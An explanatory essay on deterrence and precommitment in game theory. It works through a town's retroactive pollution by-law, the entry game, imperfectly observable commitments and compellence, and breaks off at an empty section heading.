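# Can precommitment deter an agent whose threatened action has already been carried out?

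## The question and the game used to answer it

Deterrence means keeping an agent from doing something by the prospect of a penalty. Precommitment means binding one's own later choices so that one cannot or will not revise them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats the two together. Imposing a penalty usually hurts whoever imposes it, so others may not believe the threat, and precommitment is the standard way to make it credible. In the textbook case, the commitment comes before the temptation, and it is less clear what a commitment made afterwards can do.

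Suppose a factory empties a tank of solvent into a river in March, when the town downstream has no rule about solvent. In June the council passes a by-law that withdraws the operating permit of any firm that has dumped solvent since January, and words it so that no later council can grant an exception. The council accepts that closing the factory will cost the town some tax revenue. Can the by-law deter the dumping?

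The obvious answer is no, because by June the solvent has been in the river for three months, and no council vote can change what the managers believed or did in March. The American economist Thomas Schelling reached the same point by asking how a person might protect himself against a threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that the best defence is to "carry out the act before the threat is made", because then nobody has a reason or a commitment to retaliate.

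There are two problems with the obvious answer. First, the managers may have expected the by-law before it existed, perhaps because a neighbouring town had passed a similar one or because the council was known for retaliating. In that case they already expected a penalty in March, and deterrence works through what people expect. Second, the factory still has its tank, which will fill again, so a by-law that comes too late for March may still affect what the managers do in September, depending on how the council worded it.

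In this example, the factory is the agent, the party that does or may do the act someone wants to prevent. The town is the rule-maker, the party that announces a rule and would have to carry out its penalty.

### Threats, promises and what makes them believable

Schelling describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by influencing what that party expects one to do. Slantchev (2014), in lecture notes, defines a threat as a pledge to make an opponent worse off if he acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to make him better off if he acts in line with them. Schelling uses "threat" more narrowly, for something a party says it will do although it would plainly prefer not to when the moment comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. He makes a threat if he says he will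 shoot. The town's by-law is also a threat in this sense, because closing the factory hurts the town.

Promises need to be made binding just as much as threats do. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet but has no way to make the oath binding. He also points out that companies value the "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its word. Most threats include a promise not to impose the penalty if the agent holds back, since an agent who will be penalized either way has nothing to gain by holding back.

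A threat is credible if the party making it would choose to carry it out, or could not avoid doing so, after it failed to deter. Threats that would hurt the party carrying them out are hard to make credible. Schelling observed that once the agent has ignored the threat, it can no longer deter, and only the commitment is left to motivate the penalty. Both sides would then be glad to find a way out. An agent that can foresee this will discount the threat from the start, unless the rule-maker has removed the way out in advance.

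Schelling lists several ways of closing it. A party can stake its reputation, sign a contract with an outsider, or hand the matter to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, says any such device must be irreversible and observable by the other side. He illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window wins if the other driver sees it happen.

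*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces precommitment to a 1956 essay on bargaining, which Schelling wrote with negotiations over American foreign aid in mind. Schelling argued that an executive free to strike any deal tends to give ground, whereas one constrained by Congress can hold its position. He applied the idea to military questions after spending the summer of 1957 at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Until then, game theorists had mostly ignored the problem. According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), the German economist Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that the prevailing theory of cooperative games assumed such difficulties did not arise. Selten offered his answer a year later, and the game below illustrates it.

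### The base game

In the game, an agent first chooses whether to act. A rule-maker sees the choice and, if the agent has acted, decides whether to impose a penalty. The act raises the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers the rule-maker's by 10. The penalty lowers the agent's payoff by 6 and the rule-maker's by 2. If the agent does not act, both get 0.

| What happens | Agent | Rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
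| The agent does not act | 0 | 0 |
| The agent acts and no penalty follows | 4 | −10 |
| The agent acts and the rule-maker imposes the penalty | 4 − 6 = −2 | −10 − 2 = −12 |

In the river example, the factory saves 4 by skipping proper disposal, the town suffers a harm of 10, the permit is worth 6 to the factory, and the town loses 2 in tax if it closes the factory. Each column ranks outcomes for one party only, and the argument doesn't require comparing the town's 2 with the factory's 6.

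The game has the same structure as the entry game, a standard textbook example that Osborne (2004) uses to introduce the subject in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. In the entry game, a challenger decides whether to enter a market, and the firm already in it decides whether to fight or acquiesce. The incumbent wants the challenger to stay out, but once the challenger has entered, fighting hurts the incumbent as well as the challenger.

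### Without commitment, the agent acts

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which finds the best choice at the last move and works back to the first, assuming a best choice at every point. Here the rule-maker moves last. By then the agent has acted, and the 10 is lost whatever happens next. Imposing the penalty would leave the rule-maker at −12 and letting the matter drop would leave it at −10, so it lets the matter drop. The agent works this out beforehand, compares 4 for acting with 0 for not acting, and acts. The game ends at 4 for the agent and −10 for the rule-maker.

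Schwalbe and Walker (1997) think the first proof by backward induction is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Many textbooks credit the method to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and his 1913 article on chess, but Schwalbe and Walker went back to the German original for *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that he had used a different argument.

Announcing a punishment before the agent moves doesn't help the rule-maker if the announcement isn't binding, because the rule-maker still faces the same choice at the last move, and the agent can see that. Collins gives an everyday example in which a customer threatens to complain about bad service. After bad service, the customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet. The company gets 2 from bad service and 1 from good, so it serves him badly whether he makes the threat or not.

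The empty threat would still pass an older test for a solution, the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. The base game has two such equilibria. In one, the agent acts and the rule-maker would not punish. In the other, the rule-maker's strategy is to punish any act, and the agent refrains. The second qualifies because the agent, given that strategy, prefers 0 to −2, while the rule-maker loses nothing by holding a strategy it never has to carry out. The weakness, according to Slantchev (2014) in *National Security Strategy*, is that the test requires strategies to be best only at the beginning of the game, not partway through.

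A subgame is whatever remains of a game after some sequence of moves. In 1965 Selten proposed that strategies should be best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Strategies that meet this requirement form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the subgame that begins once the agent has acted, punishing gives −12 and relenting gives −10, so "punish any act" is not a best reply and only the first equilibrium survives. Selten originally called such equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he conceded that the word had been premature, gave it to a stricter concept, and renamed the old one "subgame perfect".

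The result depends on the 2 that the rule-maker loses by punishing, even though it is small next to the 10. If the rule-maker lost nothing, it would be indifferent between punishing and not punishing once the agent had acted, and both equilibria would be subgame-perfect. Osborne analyzes a variant of the entry game with this feature, in which the challenger can no longer use backward induction to predict how the incumbent will respond. If the rule-maker enjoyed punishing, it would need no commitment, and its announcement would be what Schelling calls a warning.

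### With a binding rule that the agent knows about, it refrains

With precommitment, the rule-maker moves first. It binds itself to impose the penalty if the agent acts, and the agent learns of this before choosing. The rule-maker has no decision left to make after the agent chooses. The agent gets 4 − 6 = −2 if it acts and 0 if it refrains, so it refrains. Both sides get 0, so the rule-maker is 10 better off than it was without the commitment, and it avoids the loss of 2 from imposing the penalty.

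A successful threat never has to be carried out, so if the rule is truly binding, the rule-maker's own loss from imposing the penalty doesn't affect the agent's decision. The rule deters just as well if that loss is 20 instead of 2. Schelling stressed this point against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who had held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the threatened party more than the party making it. The size of the agent's penalty does matter, because it has to exceed the 4 that the agent gains by acting. With a penalty of 3, the agent would act for a net gain of 1, and the rule-maker would have to lose 2 more on top of the 10 it had already lost. That would leave the rule-maker worse off than if it had never committed to the rule.

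The binding also need not be absolute. Suppose the rule-maker deposits a sum with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it lets an act go unpunished. Once the agent has acted, the rule-maker compares −12 for punishing with −10 minus the deposit for relenting, so any deposit above 2 makes punishing the better choice. Schelling also treats commitments in this looser way, as fines that parties impose on themselves for backing down. A fine that is too small changes nothing, because everyone can see that the party would rather pay it.

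In this game, the rule-maker has no incentive to break the rule's promise that an agent which refrains will go unpunished. Punishing an innocent agent would lower the rule-maker's payoff by 2 and gain it nothing.

The threat to "punish any act" is empty in one solution and effective in the other, although the words are the same. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) shows that the two are the same mathematical object, a function from the first player's possible moves to the second player's replies. They differ in when the second player becomes bound by it. If he is still free after the first player has moved, he faces a *fait accompli* and chooses the reply that is best for him. If he could bind himself beforehand, the first player has to choose with the reply to each move already fixed. In the paper's numerical example, the second player gets 2 in the first case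 and 3 in the second. The proof takes the order of commitments as given and assumes that every commitment binds absolutely, but neither can be taken for granted in real cases.

The favourable solution therefore requires that the rule-maker bound itself before the agent moved and that the agent knew it. The council's by-law does not meet the first condition. The text of the by-law, which dates from June, cannot show whether the managers had anything in March that could stand in for the second.

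### What to check, and in what order

Judging a case of this kind requires answering several questions, and it helps to take them in order because each answer narrows the next question.

1. Who moved when, and what did each side know at the time?
2. Which part of the agent's conduct is finished, and which part can still change? Getting an agent to stop or undo something is a different task from deterrence, and Schelling's name for it is compellence.
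3. Did the agent have reason to expect the penalty before anyone announced it?
4. Could the agent read the rule-maker's disposition, meaning the standing fact about how the rule-maker would choose in such a situation, whether or not it had said so?
5. What does the agent value, if it is the kind of agent that can copy itself? The 6 in the base game assumes a single agent that minds losing 6.
6. If there are copies, how large must the penalty be, and which of them should it fall on?

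## Establish the order of moves and what the agent knew

Whether a rule could have deterred an act depends on when the rule-maker bound itself, when the agent learned of the rule, and when the agent acted. In the river case, the agent acted in March and the by-law followed in June. An agent can expect a rule before it exists but can learn of it only once it exists, so the three events can happen in only three orders.

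| Order of the dates | River example | What the agent had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, learned, acted | The council publishes the by-law in January, and the managers decide in March | The rule itself |
| Bound, acted, learned | The council passes the by-law in a closed session in January, and the managers hear of it in June | A guess about whether a rule exists |
| Acted, bound, learned | The council passes the by-law in June | A guess about whether a rule will exist |

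### A rule adopted after the act

In the version of the base game that represents the June by-law, the agent chooses first. Once the rule-maker has seen the act, it can drop the matter, impose the penalty, or use a new option, which is to adopt a binding rule that requires the penalty.

| What the rule-maker does after the act | Agent | Rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the matter | 4 | −10 |
| Imposes the penalty | −2 | −12 |
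| Adopts a binding rule that requires the penalty | −2 | −12 |

The bottom two rows are identical. Binding oneself is useful when someone else has yet to choose and will choose differently because of it. Here the agent has no choice left, so adopting the rule just means choosing the penalty. The council has no reason to pass the by-law if it would otherwise have let the matter drop, and if it is willing to pass it, it could have withdrawn the permit directly.

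The managers' decision in March depended on how likely they thought they were to lose the permit if they dumped. Call this probability *q*. Dumping had an expected value of 4 − 6*q* and holding back was worth 0, so they would have held back if *q* was above two thirds. At 80 per cent, dumping had an expected value of −0.8, and at 50 per cent it had an expected value of 1. The vote in June could not raise *q*, and a high enough *q* would have deterred them even if the council had never voted. Establishing where such a belief might come from, and whether the managers were justified in holding it, would require separate evidence.

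What the council knew also matters. Suppose it votes in June, after the factory has acted, but has no idea whether the factory dumped solvent. It is then choosing a rule that may or may not apply to anyone, rather than a penalty for something it has seen. Neither side has seen the other's choice, so game theory treats the situation as if both had chosen at once, or as if the council had voted first and kept the vote secret.

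### A rule that existed but was secret

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy life on earth if nuclear weapons strike the country. Its leaders plan to announce the machine in a few days, but an American general sends his bombers first. The Soviet commitment was fully in place before the attack, but it had no influence on the general because he had never heard of it.

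The real Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which went into service in the mid-1980s and which Western writers call Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers have described it as semi-automatic, though accounts differ on the details. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Moscow did not announce the system. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Until then, Perimeter could add to deterrence only to the extent that American planners suspected something like it existed.

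The base game shows why a secret system of this kind is odd. Suppose the rule-maker decides whether to adopt the rule, and the agent chooses without seeing that decision. Without a rule, the rule-maker will let an act go unpunished, as before.

| Payoffs: rule-maker, agent | Agent refrains | Agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | 0, 0 | −12, −2 |
| No rule | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

There are two equilibria in which each side picks one option for certain. In one, there is no rule and the agent acts. In the other, the rule-maker adopts the rule and the agent refrains because it expects the rule. The second equilibrium depends entirely on that expectation, since the rule-maker would get the same 0 if it left the rule out without the agent knowing.

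Suppose that setting up the rule lowers the rule-maker's payoff by 1, whether or not anyone triggers it. The rule-maker is then better off without a rule that the agent cannot see, by 1 if the agent refrains and by 3 if the agent acts. So it never adopts such a rule. The agent can work this out, and acts. Perimeter must have cost a great deal, and on this reasoning a government that wanted only to deter would not have paid for it and then hidden it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later described another purpose, which was to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on a doubtful warning by assuring them of retaliation even after their own deaths. Only the Soviet leaders had to know about the system for that purpose.

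### A rule that the agent sees imperfectly

Most cases lie between a published rule and a secret one. The managers may, for example, have read about the by-law in a newspaper that sometimes gets council business wrong. The economist Kyle Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that a rule that reaches the agent with 99 per cent accuracy may not deter at all, although one would expect it to deter almost as well as a rule that reaches the agent with certainty.

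In his example, the leader moves first and corresponds to the rule-maker, and the follower corresponds to the agent. Each chooses S or C, named after the economists Stackelberg, who modelled competition between firms with a leader, and Cournot, who modelled it without one. Turocy (2016) sets out the payoffs in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
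|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, getting 6 instead of 5 or 4 instead of 3. The follower's best response to C is also C, so each gets 4.

If the leader goes first and the follower sees the move, the follower answers S with S and C with C. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it plays S. Being able to commit raises its payoff by 1.

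Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is sure that the leader has played S will treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. But then the leader can switch to C and collect 6 instead of 5, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader plays S for certain. There is an equilibrium in which the leader plays C for certain and the follower ignores the reports and plays C too, which puts the leader back at 4. The same argument works with an error rate of one in a million.

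The result depends on the follower being certain of what the leader has done. Once it is certain, it learns nothing from a fallible report of the leader's move and ignores it. The leader then has no reason to make a sacrifice to influence the follower.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on considering only pure strategies, which pick one action with certainty. If players can also use mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. They also showed that a theory for choosing among equilibria, built from earlier work, selects this one.

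In the example with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower plays S whenever the report is S, and about 49 per cent of the time when the report is C. This is an equilibrium because both players are indifferent where they mix. A report of C is as likely to be a misreported S as a true C, so the follower does equally well with either response. The leader expects about 4.99 from either move, nearly the 5 it would get if the follower saw its move perfectly. Turocy computed the equilibria for every level of accuracy and found that one with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the report is correct at least 75 per cent of the time.

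### The same noise in the base game

In the base game, the outcome depends on whether setting up the rule lowers the rule-maker's payoff. If the rule lowers that payoff only when used, "adopt the rule, refrain" remains a pure-strategy equilibrium. An agent who is sure of the rule refrains even after a report that there is none. The rule-maker could drop the rule without the agent noticing, as Bagwell's leader could switch to C, but it would gain nothing, because its payoff is 0 with or without the rule.

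That is a tie, and small doubts can break it either way. If the agent sometimes believes a report of "no rule", the rule-maker does better with the rule, provided the reports are wrong less than about 45 per cent of the time. If the agent sometimes acts regardless of the report, the rule-maker does better without the rule, because it avoids losing a further 2 on the penalty. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one subgame-perfect outcome of a game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the noisy game, but only if the payoffs contain no special coincidences. This tie is such a coincidence, so it would be unwise to rely much on it.

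With a set-up cost of 1, the tie disappears and Bagwell's argument applies in full. An agent that is certain the rule has been adopted refrains regardless of what it hears, so the rule-maker gains 1 by not adopting it. An agent that anticipates this will act. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the rule-maker adopts no rule and the agent acts, which gives the rule-maker a payoff of −10.

The reply from van Damme and Hurkens also applies here. At 1 per cent noise, one mixed equilibrium has the rule-maker adopting the rule about 99.5 per cent of the time. The agent refrains if it hears there is a rule and acts about one time in ten if it hears there is none. Even after a report of "no rule", there is a two-thirds chance that the rule exists, which makes the agent indifferent between acting and refraining. The rule-maker's expected payoff is about −1.01, compared with −1 if the agent saw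 the rule perfectly, and the act occurs in roughly 15 cases out of 10,000. In a third equilibrium, the rule-maker adopts the rule only about 2 per cent of the time and gets a payoff close to −10.

So the same game, with the same small error, can end with almost perfect deterrence or almost none, and the payoffs alone do not determine which.

### What people do when the report may be wrong

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question on students at Humboldt University in Berlin, using a game that resembled Bagwell's, with small cash payoffs. Forty economics undergraduates played each of three versions, half as leaders and half as followers. Followers received a report of the leader's choice that was accurate 100, 99 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Students played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. In the noisy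 versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope, and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to decide before opening the envelope.

Bagwell's prediction fit the results poorly. When reports were 99 per cent accurate, 13 of the 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When they were 90 per cent accurate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a later ten-round session with 22 new participants, also at 90 per cent, it rose from 3 of 11 leaders to 9. With perfect reports it stayed roughly level, at 15 in the first round and 14 in the last, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom.

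They explain that followers mostly treated the report as accurate. Followers in the noisy games read "S" on the envelope 212 times and answered with C only 16 times. Leaders learned that followers behaved this way, and they benefited from committing. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four variants of the game and reaches the same conclusion for experienced players.

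The word "experienced" matters here. In the first round at 90 per cent accuracy, half the pairs ended at the outcome Bagwell predicted. By the later rounds, players had received full feedback on the earlier ones. A factory deciding once whether to empty a tank, in a town that has never passed such a by-law, looks more like a first-round player than an experienced one.

Theory gives less support to the optimistic reading than the experiment does. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (Oechssler and Schlag, 1997) examines where various processes of learning and imitation lead in a version of the game with slightly different payoffs. Only one process, in which players continuously move towards the best reply to current play, always ended at the commitment outcome. The rest allowed the outcome without commitment. In one broad family of processes, the outcome without commitment was the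 only long-run result once random experimentation became very rare and each population exceeded one divided by the error rate, which is 100 players at 1 per cent noise and 10 at 10 per cent. Huck and Müller's groups at 10 per cent noise were larger than that and still moved towards commitment, but they played only ten rounds, which is too few to test a long-run result.

### An agent that has to pay to look

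Sometimes anyone can read the rule accurately, but doing so takes some effort. The by-law may be in a register at the town hall, for example, and take the managers an afternoon to find. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* showed that in many standard games, requiring even a little effort of this kind makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing.

The reasoning is close to Bagwell's. Managers who are sure that the by-law is in the register will not spend an afternoon confirming it. If no manager will check, the council can save the cost of setting up the by-law. Managers who foresee this will be sure there is no by-law, so they won't check either.

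The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. An earlier paper, *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005), compares two kinds of rivalry. In one, the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, and commitment loses all its value. In the other, the follower can pay to see how effective the effort was, and commitment keeps its full value as long as the cost of looking is low enough. A plausible reason is that the follower can deduce the leader's effort in advance but not how well it turned out, and so learns something by looking only in the second case.

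Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, base their objection to this line of results on that point. They argue that commitment becomes worthless in these models only because the follower has no doubt about what the leader has done and so gains nothing by checking. Real agents are rarely so sure. They may doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, and then checking is worth something to them. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports a compatible finding that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational.

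Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer illustrate this with a game in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. Only the follower knows which has happened. In their example, the leader commits if the chance of being seen is at least three quarters, and does not commit if it is two thirds or less. Between those values, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

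The base game is more favourable to the rule-maker. Suppose the set-up cost is again 1 and the managers have some chance of reading the actual by-law before they decide. If they don't read it, they act on what they expect. When they expect a rule, the council loses 1 by adopting it, and loses 10 times the chance that they read the by-law by leaving it out. Adopting is therefore better once that chance exceeds 10 per cent. Above 25 per cent, "no rule, act" is no longer an equilibrium, because the council would gain by adopting a rule even if uninformed managers were going to dump.

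In Bagwell's case, by contrast, every report is 99 per cent reliable and no pure-strategy equilibrium includes the rule. In this respect, a one-in-four chance of seeing the rule for certain supports deterrence better than a report that is almost always accurate. Anyone reconstructing what the managers knew should therefore find out how accurate the rumours were, whether the managers could have checked the text itself, and how likely they were to do so.

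### Rules that harden gradually

So far the rule-maker has bound itself at a single moment, but real commitments often form gradually. A council might announce a by-law, debate it, hire an inspector and sign contracts, with each step making it harder to back out.

In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav object to models that assume which party commits first. They use Schelling's example of an army that burns its bridges to discourage an attack. The enemy stays away if the army burns them first, but wins easily if it can commit first to attacking. A model that fixes the order of moves therefore also fixes which outcome occurs.

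In their own model, both parties announce in advance what they intend to do when a fixed deadline arrives. They may change their minds as often as they like, but each change carries a penalty that grows as the deadline approaches, so announcements go from barely binding early on to completely binding late.

The worked example is a market that opens at time 20, where changing one's mind at time *t* costs *t*. The entrant earns 3 if it enters and the incumbent does not fight, loses 10 if it enters and the incumbent fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 12 by not fighting and 10 by fighting. If the entrant enters, the incumbent gets 5 by not fighting and 2 by fighting.

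An entrant facing a fight would pay up to 10 to get out, so it can be driven off until about time 10. An incumbent facing entry gains 5 by starting a fight that drives the entrant off, so it will do this until about time 5. The entrant foresees this from the start and stays out, so the incumbent collects its 12 without fighting. If both held their positions, the incumbent would be locked in first, because it would gain only 3 by giving way while the entrant would gain 10 by leaving.

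Caruana and Einav prove that for two parties with two options each, the exact order and timing of the moves do not affect the result, as long as both can revise their plans often enough. The result depends on when each party would lose too much by turning back. With three or more parties, the order can matter.

In the base game, the rule becomes binding once the rule-maker would lose more by withdrawing it than the 2 it loses by punishing. Suppose the council announces the by-law in January, when dropping it would mean a loss of 0.5 from embarrassment. That loss rises to 1.5 by March and to 3 by May, when an inspector is under contract. If the factory dumps in March, the council does better to withdraw the by-law and end at −11.5 than to keep it and end at −12. The rule therefore starts to deter dumping some time between March and May, although the council announced it in January.

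A commitment can also be partial in what it specifies. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader that can bind itself only to a set of actions, not to a single action. If the available sets divide its options into separate intervals, its payoff falls between those it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other arrangements, it can do worse than with no commitment. In the river case, a council might bind itself to impose a penalty that costs the factory between 3 and 6. If lighter penalties cost the town less, the managers can count on a penalty of 3, which is less than the 4 they save by dumping.

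The factory's timetable is much shorter, because emptying a tank becomes irreversible within hours. If managers read the January announcement and understand that the council could not easily retreat after May, the announcement gives them a new reason to dump in March.

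## Separate the finished act from what can still be changed

Factory managers who rush to dump solvent in March because a by-law is coming will still have decisions to make when it takes effect. Suppose the solvent is heavier than water. By June, a quarter of it has washed out to sea, but the rest lies in a hollow in the riverbed, where the factory could pump it out. The tank still drips because its valve never closed properly. It will be full again in September, and a tannery upstream has a similar tank.

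| Part of the conduct | In the river case | Can a rule announced in June affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is over | The solvent that washed out to sea | No |
| What continues | The dripping valve | Yes, if leaving it open becomes worse for the factory than shutting it |
| What the agent can undo | The solvent on the riverbed | Yes, if the threat outweighs both the saving and the work of pumping |
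| Repetition by the same agent | The full tank in September | Yes, if the factory still has something to lose |
| Imitation by others | The tannery's tank | Yes, if the owners learn of the rule in time |

A retroactive rule applies to acts done before it was adopted, while a forward-looking rule applies only to later acts. The council's by-law is retroactive because it covers acts going back to January. A by-law against leaving solvent on the riverbed after 1 August would be forward-looking, even though the solvent got there in March, because the managers can still decide whether to remove it.

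Stopping an action is usually easier than undoing its effects. Shutting a valve takes a minute, while pumping out a riverbed takes equipment and money. Keeping something one has taken counts as continuing conduct. For example, an army on a captured island chooses each day to stay when it could leave.

The tannery is in the position of the agent in the base game with commitment, and a rule that its owners know about deters them. How the council treats the factory may also shape what the tannery's owners expect of the council. If an agent can copy itself, it is unclear whether a copy's act counts as the same agent repeating the act or a different agent imitating it.

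### Why it is harder to make someone stop

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling introduced the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something. A party that wants to deter can announce its rule and wait, but one that wants to compel has to start acting, or commit itself to acting, and then stop when the other side gives way.

Schelling considered compellence harder than deterrence, and the riverbed shows why. Unlike a demand not to dump, a demand to remove the solvent means little without a deadline, because the managers can always promise to begin next month, and a deadline that comes too soon makes compliance impossible. Not dumping is also clearly defined, whereas a clean riverbed is a matter of degree, and the managers may suspect that the council will ask for more once they have started. Complying is also more embarrassing,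 because managers who never dump can say they never meant to, but once there are pump trucks on the bank, the whole town can see that the factory has backed down.

A compellent threat, like any threat, also needs a promise of restraint. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the victim's pain has to appear "contingent on his behavior". A deterrent rule gives this assurance almost by itself, since firms that don't dump can see that they aren't punished. But a rule-maker trying to compel has to promise restraint towards someone who has already wronged it.

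*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, reports that officers tend to dislike this way of thinking, partly because it makes success depend on the enemy's cooperation. They would rather hold the initiative. But a council needs the factory's cooperation to get the pumping done, unless it hires its own pump trucks.

Psychology may add to the difficulty. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug asked about twice as much for it as other students thought one was worth. An agent that feels this way about what it has taken will need a stronger reason to return it than it would have needed not to take it. Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman, in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), point to reactance, the urge to defend a freedom that someone else is trying to take away.

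Nobody knows how much harder compellence is than deterrence in practice. When a threat compels, someone visibly changes course, but when a threat deters, nothing happens, and an observer can't tell whether the agent ever wanted to act. A low success rate for compellent threats therefore doesn't show that deterrent threats work better. The wording of a demand also doesn't determine whether the threat is compellent or deterrent, because "remove the solvent by August" and "do not leave solvent there after August" require the same action.

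### What happens after states seize territory

An agent can exploit the difference with a fait accompli, taking what it wants first and leaving the other side to decide whether to fight for it. Altman (2018) defines this in the lecture slides *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* as imposing a limited gain without permission and hoping the adversary will let it go. In his example, a gunman meets a rich man holding a wallet. The gunman can shoot him and take the wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or snatch it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Snatching requires no credible threat, although credibility helps the thief keep the wallet.

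The base game without commitment ends in a fait accompli, with the agent acting and the rule-maker letting the matter drop.

Altman's 2017 article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* counted how states had gained territory since 1918. His categories matched the three robbers. He treated attempts to conquer whole states as brute force, cessions of land after a public threat as coercion, and seizures of small parts of a state as faits accomplis. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports his totals for 1918 to 2016 as 112 land grabs and 13 coerced cessions, of which 82 and 2 occurred from 1945 onward. That leaves 30 and 11 before 1945, so gaining land by threat was much more common relative to seizure in the earlier period.

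The National Interest called the totals slightly misleading. Only 84 of the land grabs were distinct cases. The other 28 were immediate attempts by the victim to retake the land, which Altman counted as separate land grabs. The comparison also left out conquests by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even so, 84 to 13 is a ratio of more than six to one.

Other weaknesses matter more here. The totals count only successes, so they don't show how many threats failed. They omit threats made in private. Inferring the strategy from the size of the target involves some guesswork, because a state may seize a small area as the opening move of a larger war. Any such count also misses seizures that were deterred.

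Some of the 112 seizures were also later reversed. Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 is a land grab in Altman's sense, and Britain retook the islands within eleven weeks. Later work on how victims respond suggests that they hold back at first in roughly a third of cases, and that most attempts to reverse a seizure succeed. If so, more than a third of seizures fail early. Reversal tends to succeed when the state that took the land has underestimated the victim's resolve, because that state expected an easy conquest and gives up when it proves difficult.

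This can't be read as a success rate for compellence. A victim who sends troops to retake an island isn't waiting for the occupier to cooperate, so the outcome is weak evidence of what a threatened penalty would have done. The states also chose their targets, and Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that they increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure was less likely to start a war. Gains in such places may last because the victim didn't care enough to fight for the territory.

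Later data support the general pattern. The 2020 article found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare after 1945, while seizures of small territories with those features had not declined. *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where Altman was once a fellow, describes a new book based on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 and reports the same pattern. Altman also counted 28 separate island seizures in the century before 2018, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war.

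The gain isn't always clear. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that the material or ethnic value of the land mostly fails to explain these seizures since 1945, and that actors more often take territory to be seen taking it, often because of military officers' career incentives. An officer who has won his promotion may have little further use for the island, but he would find a public retreat humiliating, so returning it could be much harder than its material value suggests.

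Altman advises defenders to concentrate on deterrence and reversal, because they often can't physically block a small, sudden seizure. He adds that a clear declaratory policy is not a complete solution. He prefers tripwires, which are small forces stationed where an attacker would have to fight them, such as the Western garrisons in West Berlin during the Cold War. A tripwire prevents the attacker from seizing the land without a fight, but the defender has to station it there before the seizure.

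### When an agent gives way

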